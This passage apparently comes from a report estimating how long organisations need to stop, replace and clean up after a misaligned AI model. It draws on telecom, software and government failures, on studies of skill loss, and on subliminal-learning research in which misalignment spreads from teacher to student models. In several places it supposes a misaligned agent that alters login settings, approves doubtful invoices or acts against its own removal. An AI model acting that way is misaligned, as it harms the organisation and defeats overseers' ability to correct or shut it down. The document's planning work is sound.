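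Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion only in December 2024. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the programme, then gave most companies until 8 May 2026 to finish. By 15 June they had certified that 53 of 126 projects were complete (FCC, *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report*, 2026), up from 13 six months earlier (Broadband Breakfast, *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress*, 2026). Full funding and a deadline evidently helped, though the FCC still had to grant 26 extensions in May and four more in June (Neenan, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*, 2026).

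The long wait for money looks especially wasteful in hindsight. The FCC borrowed the $3.08 billion in March 2025 and had repaid it by September 2026 from an auction of radio frequencies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

Even with funding, about 35% of companies had trouble getting replacement equipment in the latest progress reports, twice the share six months earlier, and some blamed competition from other buyers. Smaller numbers reported worker shortages, bad weather or permit delays. If thousands of organisations had to stop using the same AI model in one week, they might also compete for a replacement, since a provider has limited computing capacity to sell.

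Britain gave its operators longer but dealt with the most sensitive equipment first. In July 2020 ministers banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and required them to remove any already installed by the end of 2027 (the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, 2020). The minister responsible, Oliver Dowden, put the cost at up to £2 billion and warned that a shorter timetable would raise the risk of disruption to mobile networks (Computer Weekly's *Huawei technology banned from UK national comms infrastructure*).

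The UK government made these demands legally binding in October 2022. Its *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) lists separate deadlines for different parts of the network, with fines of up to 10% of turnover or £100,000 a day. Operators had to remove Huawei equipment from sites important to national security by January 2023, and from the network core, which directs calls and data, by the end of that year. The core deadline was originally January too, but a few operators said they could not meet it without risking outages.

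BT missed even the later date. Bloomberg (2024) reported that BT had moved 30 million customers and over 99% of its core traffic by then, and that complying with the restrictions was expected to cost £500 million in total. The remaining traffic was on BT's old 2G and 3G networks. An organisation removing a model should likewise expect the last requests to come from an old application that nobody wants to change.

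Work on the rest of the British network was still under way in January 2026. Tarre (2026), in *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals*, cites the founder of a company that installs signal boosters, who said the work was taking longer than expected but who has an interest in drawing attention to bad reception. Better evidence is hard to get. When somebody asked Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, for a list of operators' breaches, it replied that it did not hold one and referred the request to the responsible ministry (*Freedom of Information request* (2026)).

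Neither programme gives a useful estimate of how quickly a hosted model could be removed, because that wouldn't require work on masts. But Britain's order of work is worth copying. It stopped new installations years before the final deadline and cleared the most sensitive places early. By contrast, some Pentagon staff kept building workflows with Claude after the order to remove it.

### Software flaws under attack

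Thousands of organisations have to patch dangerous software every week, so patching provides far more data than any single ban. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. When it started the list in November 2021, it gave federal agencies two weeks to fix most newly discovered flaws.

Organisations in general take much longer. The median time to fix a flaw on CISA's list was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, according to Verizon's annual report on data breaches (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). The roughly 13,000 organisations in the data had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. Much of the evidence comes from the security company Qualys, which contributed over a billion records of fixes (Abbasi, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Such records are more reliable than executives' estimates, although companies that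 pay for this monitoring are probably more careful than average.

The two figures probably count different things, which would explain how the median of 43 days can imply that organisations fixed at least half when the other figure is only 26%. The median would count each detection separately, such as one flaw on one laptop, while the 26% would count flaws that an organisation had fixed everywhere. Suppose a company has 1,000 affected laptops. It fixes 500 by day 43 and 950 by day 120, but after a year 15 are still not fixed, because ten belong to people on long leave and five are in storage. The company's median is 43 days, but the flaw doesn't count towards the 26%.

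This long tail matters more as the number of copies grows. If each of 100 computers independently has a 99% chance of being fixed by a certain day, the probability that all 100 are fixed by then is only 37%. Since stop time depends on the last copy, an organisation with many self-hosted copies should pay little attention to the median fix time.

Organisations are slow to patch these flaws even though they know the flaws are dangerous. According to CyberScoop, attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of the breaches Verizon studied, up from 20%, and Verizon blames the number of flaws and the lack of time to patch them. A finding of misalignment would be rarer and should get more attention than one patch among hundreds.

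Vulnerable copies of Log4j, a free component that programmers use to record what their software does, are still in use despite wide publicity about the flaw. In December 2021 researchers disclosed that an attacker could take over many programs by getting them to record a particular line of text. A US government review board reported in 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response, and predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer.

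Estimates of how many vulnerable copies of Log4j remain depend on whether they count organisations or applications. The security company Tenable found in October 2022 that 72% of organisations still had at least one vulnerable system. In late 2023 Veracode, which checks companies' code, found versions with the original flaw in 2.8% of the applications it examined that used Log4j. Most copies had gone, but many organisations had probably missed one. Tenable also found that 29% of fixed systems later became vulnerable again. This can happen when staff restore an old backup or install a product that contains the old version.

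### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike sells security software that it updates remotely. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out an update that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate, and airlines, hospitals and banks had lost important systems.

Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but most of the others could not stay on long enough to download the correction. Staff had to start each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file, often by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first needed a recovery key, which some organisations had stored on servers that had also crashed.

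CrowdStrike said that 97% of its Windows installations were online by 25 July and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers that had been restored was lower. CrowdStrike stopped the update in just over an hour, but restoring the affected computers took ten days or more.

An AI agent could leave an organisation in a similar position. For example, if a misaligned agent has changed the login system's settings, blocking the agent does not restore them, and the administrators who could restore them may be unable to log in. They need a way to log in that does not depend on the agent or anything it can alter, and a copy of the recovery keys that they can read when the network is down.

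### Knight Capital's failed removal

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, made its problem worse by removing the wrong code. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician installing new trading code on eight servers in July 2012 forgot one of them. That server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

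When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending unwanted orders. Power Peg originally stopped once it filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that kept count and never retested the function. The system made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the system was still trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then started running Power Peg too. The firm had no written procedure for such an emergency. Before the market opened, its systems had also sent 97 automatic emails that mentioned an error involving Power Peg, but staff missed them because they did not treat such messages as alerts.

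Returning software to an earlier version is a standard response to a fault, and it worked for OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o. But it is dangerous when nobody is sure what the earlier version does. A company that restores last month's version of an application may restore the line of code that calls the misaligned model. It would be safer to disconnect the application from everything it can affect, then look for the cause. If Knight Capital had disconnected all eight servers in the first minute, it would have lost some business, but far less than the $460 million it did lose.

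### What made removal fast or slow

The cases differ in too many ways for us to measure the effect of any one condition, but the faster ones often had the same few advantages. Remote control made the biggest difference to stop time. CrowdStrike could withdraw its update from a single place, whereas BT had to move its customers to new equipment and Log4j's developers could only publish a corrected version. An organisation that sends all its requests to AI models through a gateway has much the same advantage as CrowdStrike.

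Remote control is of little use for copies nobody knows about, so the time needed to remove the last copies depends largely on having an inventory. Agencies found Kaspersky-branded products in a month or two, but had no reliable way to find its code inside other companies' devices. An inventory is likely to be the hardest condition to meet for most organisations with hosted models. They can block a known model in minutes and rent another the same day, but they may not know which of their suppliers use the misaligned one.

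A ready substitute matters mainly because people hesitate to switch off something they need. Agencies could buy another antivirus program, while telecoms companies had to wait for replacement equipment and then install it. A lack of funding can also delay removal. Replacing a model usually costs far less than the billions needed to replace Huawei equipment, but a department that has to pay for engineers and reviewers out of its existing budget may well postpone the work. Whoever orders the removal should therefore also provide the money.

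Deadlines seem to work best when they apply to whoever has to remove the technology and carry a penalty for missing them. British operators faced fines, and BT moved nearly all its core traffic on time, while many American companies kept Kaspersky's software after a ban aimed at its seller. Dowden's warning about outages, the main argument against a very short deadline, applies to restoring the work but much less to stopping a model whose job people can do by hand for a while. An organisation can therefore set a deadline of hours for cutting off the model's access and a separate one of weeks for replacing it.

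## Carrying on without the model and correcting its past work

An organisation can stop a misaligned model within hours and keep operating if enough staff still know how to do the model's work and can take over until a replacement is ready. It also has to deal with everything the model produced or set up, which usually takes much longer than stopping it.

### Whether people keep their skills

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Some clinics use an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, and counted only the procedures in which the doctors worked without it. In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4%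 of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648 procedures. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of skill loss.

The fall of about a fifth within months may not mean that the doctors lost skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections to that interpretation. The patients examined before the fall differed from those examined after it in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly.

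A Norwegian trial more closely resembles the situation after a removal, because it tested doctors once they had stopped using the AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before, during and after their use of an AI system. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they used the AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% before to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's rate after using the AI differed significantly from its rate before.

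Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may fade once the AI is gone. But each Norwegian doctor had used the system for only 69 to 312 procedures, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer in the last phase. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who have relied on a model for years. Colonoscopy is also a mild test of whether people lose skills, because a doctor using AI still performs the whole procedure, whereas an employee may have had no practice at answering complaints if a model has done it since 2024.

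People can perform worse immediately after losing an AI assistant, even if they have used it for only a few minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of 1,222 people an AI assistant for a set of problems, then took it away without warning. In one experiment with fractions, those who lost the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone throughout. In a reading test, the scores were 76% and 89%. People who said they had mostly asked the assistant for answers did worst on the fractions, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people who had never had it.

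The participants faced no penalty for wrong answers, so some may simply have stopped trying. Employees with a job to keep would probably try harder. Still, a manager should not judge how well staff could work by hand from how well they work with a model. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people's results with AI overestimated their later results without it. Participants in that study chose whether to use the AI, so weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for it, but either way their results with AI were a poor guide to how they would do without it.

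### How people work when a model is unavailable

Many people who lose a model for a short time seem to wait for it to come back. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, were asked to go without language models for four working days. They underestimated how long tasks would take, accepted lower standards in their writing, and abandoned or postponed some tasks. One said they had been putting things off and should start now that the study was over.

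*AIDA* (2026) compares a register of AI outages with the release of automated trading programs on Ethereum, a blockchain. During hours when OpenAI's services were failing, developers released new programs at about 68% of the usual rate (plausible range 48% to 94%). Releases recovered on the third day after a disruption began, which suggests that developers had delayed the work instead of doing it by hand.

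Staff can reasonably wait for a model to return during an outage but not after a removal, so managers have to make clear that it is not coming back. Otherwise, staff may leave the hardest tasks untouched for weeks, and the organisation will think its manual fallback is working better than it is.

Older evidence is more encouraging. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studied programmers on GitHub when Italy suddenly banned ChatGPT in 2023. According to the review *AI and jobs* (2025), the ban did not change the overall productivity of experienced programmers, and less experienced ones produced more and better work without ChatGPT. However, ChatGPT was then only a few months old and much worse at programming than current models, so few people can have depended on it. A similar ban today would probably do more harm.

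Another provider's model is usually a quicker fallback than manual work, but it can fail too. On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, and their providers identified no common cause (CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*). An organisation that has just switched models should therefore keep enough people available to handle the most urgent cases.

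### When too few people are left

A company may no longer have staff who can do the model's work, because it laid them off once the model took over or did not replace those who left.

Suppose 25 people at a company each used to answer 40 complaints a day, or 1,000 in total. A model now answers most complaints, only eight of the people remain, and complaints have risen to 1,200 a day. If the company switches the model off, the eight can answer 320 a day, and the backlog grows by 880 a day. After three weeks, or 15 working days, 13,200 complaints are waiting. If a replacement model then takes over all the new complaints, the eight people need about 41 more working days to clear the old ones, so replies are late for about eleven weeks in total.

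The company could give the backlog to the new model as well, but an untried model would then have its heaviest load in its first days. New employees could help, though the same eight people would have to train them.

Lost skill matters much less in this example than lost staff. If the eight were a fifth slower than they used to be, the backlog after three weeks would be 14,160 complaints instead of 13,200. With all 25 people at full speed, it would be 3,000.

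A small team can still prevent the worst harm if it knows which cases to take first. If a fifth of the complaints are urgent, the eight people can answer all 240 of those each day with some time to spare. If the misaligned model also sorted complaints by urgency, the company needs another way to sort them, such as a simple search for words like "eviction" or "injury".

### What the model leaves behind

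After a model is switched off, its past decisions remain in the organisation's records, and other systems may have copied them. For example, a model might have rated a customer as a bad risk in one database, and that rating might then have been copied into a monthly report and a partner company's files. Correcting the database entry doesn't correct the copies, so staff have to trace where each kind of record went.

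Code that the model wrote also keeps running after the model is removed. In the Ethereum data, trading programs already in operation stayed at 99% of their normal activity during AI outages. Suspect code therefore stays in use until somebody reviews or replaces it. Reviewers should start with code that handles money, personal data or access rights. They should test the code as well as read it, because code from a capable model usually looks tidy even when it is unsound.

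An agent may also have left scheduled tasks and access keys. Suppose an agent that chases unpaid invoices wrote a program to email late payers every Monday. The program does not call the model, so it will keep sending emails after the model is removed. Staff can find many such leftovers by listing everything the agent's accounts created. They should also replace any password or key the agent could read, because copies may remain in its notes. Replacing keys can take days in a large organisation, because other programs may use the same keys and will stop working until staff update them. A misaligned model might act against its own removal, so staff should make these checks even if it seemed to stop normally.

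Access rights and scheduled tasks come first because they can cause new damage. Most old records can wait a little longer, unless somebody is about to act on them, for example by making a payment due tomorrow.

### Models trained on the old model's outputs

Organisations often use a large model's answers to train a smaller, cheaper one. If the large model approved doubtful invoices, the small one will learn to approve them too. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that deleting the bad examples and training the small model again is not always enough.

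In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues, who first reported the effect in 2025, told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as the owl, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then named the teacher's animal as its favourite more often than before. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Students also became misaligned when they trained on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

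The 2025 experiments found this effect only when teacher and student shared the same base model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical explanation. If two models start from the same weights, a training step that brings the student's answers closer to the teacher's also tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's, which may transfer other traits. This explanation does not apply to models that start from different weights.

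Later work suggests that the effect can occur without a shared base but is much stronger with one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models on number sequences and counted a student as affected if it favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students were affected, and their probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in different orders, 19% were affected, typically by less than one percentage point.

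Transfer between different models was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of its text, occurring in 26 of 30 pairings. This matters more to AI developers than to most deploying organisations, which usually have only the text of a hosted model's answers.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, and usually weakened or vanished when the student's system prompt differed between training and testing. But Tang and colleagues observed it after retraining all the weights, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates it on seven new tasks. Many of these experiments involved harmless preferences, so they are weak evidence of how often serious misalignment would spread through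 ordinary business data.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) gave larger open models harmful habits in subjects such as medical advice, then used them as teachers to train student models on harmless requests. The students became misaligned even when they wrote the training text and the teacher only scored it. Further training on good examples, or with an aligned teacher, largely reversed the misalignment, even when the examples came from a different subject.

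A company that used a model's answers to fine-tune another copy of the same model is therefore most at risk. Its safest response is to retrain from a base model it still trusts, using examples that the suspect model did not write. If there are too few such examples, the company's next best option is to retrain the affected model on good ones and then test it for the original fault. A small open model trained on another provider's answers is less likely to have inherited hidden traits, but it may still have learned from openly bad decisions.

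### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two government failures show how long correction can take when a system has harmed many people. Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of having been overpaid benefits between 2015 and 2019, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). It spread a person's yearly income evenly over every fortnight, so somebody who had worked for half the year could appear to have earned money while claiming benefits. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims until 2019.

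| Stage of correction | Date | Time since use ended |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt: government pays most refunds | Late 2020 | About 1 year |
| Robodebt: payments from first settlement | September 2022 | About 3 years |
| Robodebt: first individually assessed payments from second settlement | Mid-2028 (expected) | About 9 years |
| Netherlands: officials finish nearly all assessments | End of 2025 | About 6 years |
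| Netherlands: all affected parents have compensation | End of 2027 (target) | About 8 years |

The Australian refunds were fairly quick, probably because the debts depended on the same faulty calculation and the government did not have to judge each person's case from scratch. Compensation took much longer. The first settlement paid about A$112 million (Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* and its later notice). The claimants' law firm, Gordon Legal, appealed against it in 2024, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million. The roughly 125,000 people who had registered could choose a fixed payment, due between October 2026 and March 2027, or wait for an individual assessment (Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*).

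Even the compensation payments required further work, because they could reduce a victim's other benefits. The government is therefore exempting them from income tests, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

In the Netherlands, officials assessed each family individually. About 69,500 parents had come forward by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publications service. By the end of 2025 officials had assessed all of them except a few groups, such as parents who were hard to reach. The government told the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026) that more than €1.7 billion had been paid, an average of about €40,400 per affected parent. These figures imply roughly 42,000 compensated parents, far more than the 26,000 families in the original parliamentary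 inquiry. An organisation's first count of the people its model has harmed may also be too low.

Even after an assessment, parents can claim for further losses, such as a lost home or job. By 1 March 2026, 1,069 had chosen one of the routes for claiming, but only 130 had submitted their claims, according to a government document in Officiële Bekendmakingen. Ministers still aim to compensate everyone by the end of 2027 (Officiële Bekendmakingen).

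Both cases are near the upper end of what an organisation should expect, because courts and parliaments were involved, officials' own conduct had added to the harm, and many victims had lost large sums. A company that used a model to draft marketing emails would have almost nothing to repay, while an insurer or bank that had wrongly refused thousands of customers would be in a position much more like these governments'.

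### Estimating clean-up time

For work that people have to check one item at a time, a simple formula gives a first estimate:

review time = days in use × (outputs per day ÷ checks per day)

If an agent approved 500 invoices a day and six reviewers can each check 40 a day (240 in total), the team needs just over two days to review each day of the agent's work. Reviewing a year's work, or 250 working days, takes about 521 working days. Doubling the number of reviewers would halve the review time, as would discovering the problem in half the time, which is another reason to monitor a model after deploying it.

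The people who review the model's past work are often the same people who are doing its current work by hand. In the complaints example, the eight remaining employees are also the best judges of the model's old answers, but they cannot start reviewing those until they have cleared the backlog. A company that plans for them to do both jobs at once will underestimate how long the clean-up will take.

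Staff need not check each item individually when a fixed rule gives the right answer. A program can recalculate 125,000 discounts overnight, though people would still have to correct the wrong ones and tell the customers. Sampling can show whether a full review is worthwhile, but it does not find every error. Even if 300 randomly chosen payment approvals are all sound, a year's 125,000 could include more than 1,000 bad ones, so it makes sense to check every large payment and sample the rest.

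A model from another provider can screen old records and flag some for people to examine. People should also check some of the records it doesn't flag, because different models often make the same mistakes.

These examples and the two government cases suggest that clean-up times vary widely. Summaries and drafts that nobody will use again need hardly any review. Correcting decisions that a program can recalculate might take a few weeks to a year, including repayments. Correcting those that require individual judgement could easily take one to three years at a large organisation, and claims for serious harm can continue for most of a decade.

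All these estimates assume the organisation has logs. If it has to rely on affected people to come forward, as the Netherlands did, registration alone can take years.

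## Estimated removal times by kind of integration

Removal time depends mainly on what the organisation has built around the model and what the model has done. The table gives a typical and a slow time for each kind of integration, counted from the decision to remove the model. About half of organisations should take less than the typical time, and perhaps one in ten would take longer than the slow one. The letter after each figure shows its main basis: O for observed removals or replacements of AI models, S for surveys, A for analogy with other technology or older systems, and J for judgement.

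| Integration | Stop: typical | Stop: slow | Restoration: typical | Restoration: slow | Clean-up: typical | Clean-up: slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff chat assistant | 1 day (O) | 2 weeks (J) | 1 week (O) | 1 month (S) | 1 week (J) | 3 months (J) |
| Fixed-prompt application | 1 day (J) | 6 weeks (A) | 3 weeks (S) | 3 months (O) | 1 month (J) | 1 year (A) |
| Document answering | 1 day (J) | 6 weeks (A) | 1 month (S) | 4 months (J) | 2 months (J) | 1 year (J) |
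| Agent | 1 day (J) | 2 months (A) | 2 months (O) | 7 months (O) | 1 year (J) | 3 years (A) |
| Fine-tuned model | 1 day (J) | 2 months (A) | 2 months (J) | 6 months (J) | 6 months (J) | 2 years (J) |
| Bought product | 1 week (J) | 6 months (A) | 1 month (J) | 6 months (A) | 2 months (J) | 1 year (J) |

Twenty of the 36 figures are judgements and only five come from observed cases, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the exact times. The figures assume managers treat removal as urgent and switch the model off before they have a replacement. If they wait for a replacement, as the Pentagon did for 220 days, the stop time becomes as long as the restoration time.

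### Where the figures come from

Typical stop times are short because blocking a known hosted model is easy. The US health department cut off its staff's access to Claude within a day. Slow stop times are mostly due to the search for forgotten uses. Organisations took a median of about six weeks to fix a software flaw that attackers were using, and US agencies needed roughly two months to find Kaspersky's products. An official expected removing Kaspersky's code from other companies' devices to take more than a year. The estimate for bought products is about half that, since a software supplier can usually change a hosted model remotely.

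The restoration times for staff assistants come from the State Department's one-week switch and from Zapier's survey, in which most executives expected to change vendors within four weeks. The typical times for applications and document answering come from Marshall's survey of companies that had swapped a model. The slow time for a fixed-prompt application comes from Kim's finding that 55% of late fixes arrived within three months of a shutdown. Many of the developers who made those fixes had nobody telling them to hurry, so an organisation ordered to remove a model should seldom take longer.

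The agent figures come from Tursio's first migration, which took a couple of months, and from the Pentagon. Neither system was strictly an agent, but developers had fitted many parts of each to one model. Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to replace a fine-tuned model, so that row's estimate has the least evidence behind it. For a bought product, the slow case resembles leaving a cloud provider, because the buyer may have to choose and install another product.

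Clean-up times depend more on the model's job than on its integration. Staff might need a day to check the work of an agent that books meeting rooms, but years to check the decisions of a model that rejects loan applications using a simple prompt. The table assumes an agent that has made individual decisions about money for about a year. The two clean-up figures based on analogy come from Australia's Robodebt scheme, which took about one year to pay most refunds and about three years to pay its first settlement.

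### How the steps combine

When steps depend on each other, their times add up. If engineers need two weeks to adapt a prompt, three to test it and one to get approval, the replacement takes six weeks. A five-week security review of the new provider adds no time if it can run alongside the first two steps, because it finishes when the testing does. Work by the same people cannot run in parallel, so two three-week jobs for one engineer take six weeks.

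An organisation has removed the model only when it has repaired every use, so the total time is the time its slowest use takes. It is therefore much less likely to finish by a given date than to repair any single use by then. If each of four uses independently had a 55% chance of repair within three months, the chance of repairing all four would be 0.55⁴, or about 9%. To have a 90% chance of repairing all four, the organisation would need about a 97% chance for each.

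Real uses are not independent. Kim's fixes came from separate projects, whereas four uses in one company may share engineers, a contract and a security review. Suppose the company cannot replace the model in any use until a shared review ends, and the review has a 70% chance of ending in time. If each use then has a 79% chance of repair, the chance for any single use is still 55%, but the chance for all four rises from about 9% to about 27%. This is because delays tend to happen together, so the company more often finishes everything or nothing. Sharing can also reduce the chance below 9%, for example if there are only enough engineers to repair two uses in three months.

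### An insurer with four uses of one model

Suppose the imaginary insurer whose agent had settled 60,000 claims also uses the same model in a staff assistant that answers call-centre staff's questions from policy documents, and in bought software that summarises customers' calls. Only this model has the fault. The previous version is no longer available, but the same provider sells another model that passes the insurer's tests, and the existing contract covers it.

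Engineers block the model at the gateway and revoke its keys within an hour, which stops the three uses they know about. Employees need a week to get used to the new model in their assistant. For document answering, two engineers spend a week preparing the replacement, a week adapting the prompt and two weeks testing it, and approval takes another week. Claims handlers need three weeks to reach an acceptable pace with the older rule-based program.

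Nobody remembers that the call-centre software uses the model until the end of week 2. Its supplier turns off the summaries a week later and has another model working by the end of week 8. In between, staff write the summaries by hand, and callers wait longer than the insurer considers acceptable.

Six reviewers start on the old claims after week 3. Together they check 240 a day and finish 50 weeks later. The last corrections and repayments take another four weeks. Other staff check samples of the remaining work and find no need for a full review. The example excludes holidays, appeals and lawsuits.

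| Use | Stop | Restoration | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant | 1 hour | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Document answering | 1 hour | 5 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Claims agent | 1 hour | 3 weeks | 57 weeks |
| Call-centre software | 3 weeks | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Whole insurer | 3 weeks | 8 weeks | 57 weeks |

Finishing the document program three weeks earlier would not change any of the totals, but finding the call-centre software on the first day would cut the stop time to one week and the restoration time to six weeks.

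The rule-based program also saves a lot of time, because without it the insurer would have to wait for a new claims agent. If building, testing and approving one takes ten weeks, and the same two engineers must first spend five weeks on document answering, claims work would not recover until week 15. A second team could start immediately and finish in week 10.

### Three different findings about the fault

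The insurer's removal times depend heavily on how far the fault extends. The best case is that only a new version is bad and the provider still offers a trusted predecessor. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o was such a case, and when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its older models stayed available. If the insurer installed the bad version three months ago and kept its earlier prompts and tests, it can return its three known uses to the old version within two weeks. The call-centre supplier turns off the bad version and returns to the old one at the end of week 3. Only 15,000 claims need review, so clean-up takes about 20 weeks.

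A finding against the provider's whole family of models is much worse. There is little evidence on how long changing providers takes, but suppose the contract and security review for a new one takes six weeks. Engineers adapt and test the document program during that time, including an extra week to replace the embedding model. Approval takes another week, and the program returns in week 7. The staff assistant returns the same week. The call-centre supplier built its product on the distrusted family and needs 20 weeks from the day the insurer contacts it, so summaries return in week 22. If the claims agent ran on an older model from that family during the previous year, the reviewers have another 60,000 claims to check, and clean-up takes 107 weeks.

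Removal is slowest when several providers are affected, or when all of a provider's customers try to leave at once. The insurer may then have a contract and a tested prompt but not enough computing capacity. Suppose it waits 26 weeks for capacity and needs one more week to restart its services. In the meantime, three of the six reviewers stop reviewing old claims to help call-centre staff look up answers, which extends the clean-up to 119 weeks.

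| Finding | Stop | Restoration | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer trusts the previous version | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 20 weeks |
| The insurer trusts another model from the provider | 3 weeks | 8 weeks | 57 weeks |
| The insurer distrusts the whole family | 3 weeks | 22 weeks | 107 weeks |
| Replacement capacity is short as well | 3 weeks | 27 weeks | 119 weeks |

The stop time is the same in every row because it depends on finding the call-centre software. A finding against a whole family would give the insurer more models to look for, but the estimates assume it has no other uses of the provider's models. Claims work recovers within three weeks in every row because the rule-based program needs no AI model.

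### Capacity when many customers switch together

The 26-week wait is a guess, because no large provider's customers have ever had to leave all at once. Providers do not usually publish their spare capacity, but they have good reason to keep it small. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), AI companies often have to buy computing power before they know how much customers will want. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that buying too much could bankrupt the company.

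Suppose three providers have equal shares of the market and each could handle 20% more work than it does now. If one provider's customers all leave, the other two can take only 40% of the displaced work. The shortage is much smaller if the provider withdraws only one model, because it can run its other models on the same computers.

Capacity was tight for much of 2026. The Claude API was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, or down for about 23 hours, The Decoder reports. Some business customers moved to OpenAI as a result. In June Google limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because it could not meet demand, according to *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026). If a customer as large as Meta could not get all the capacity it wanted in an ordinary month, an insurer switching providers in an emergency might not either.

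Buying a model through a cloud provider may not avoid the shortage. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that the company would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 and probably not in 2027 (Fortune, 2026). By November AWS had sold most of its large committed capacity through 2027. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) adds that the company reserves some capacity for customers without commitments, including Bedrock users. That should help a few customers who have to switch suddenly, but some users already report trouble renting ordinary servers on demand.

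Rate limits, which cap how much each customer can use a service, would slow a newcomer even when a provider had some capacity left. OpenAI says its limits help it manage total load, because a sharp rise in requests could strain its servers. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes its limits as maximums, "not guaranteed minimums". In May 2026 Anthropic capped spending on its lowest tier at $500 a month. If the insurer's four uses cost $40,000 a month, $500 would pay for about nine hours of normal use.

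According to Anthropic's help page, customers cannot move to a higher tier by making a deposit, and they can request higher limits only once they are using at least half of their current ones. Large customers can negotiate through sales, but in a mass switch thousands of them would be asking at once. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* said AI companies currently prefer limiting use to raising prices, so an insurer might not be able to get capacity sooner by paying more.

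A mass switch happened on a small scale in March 2026, when people left ChatGPT for Claude in protest at OpenAI's military agreement. Claude's website and app failed for several hours during the surge, and Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* suggests that the new users may help explain the failure. However, Claude's API kept working, according to Tech Newsday's *Claude experiences global outage amid surge in app downloads* (2026). A rush by businesses would put most of its load on the API, so this episode is only mild evidence about what would happen in one.

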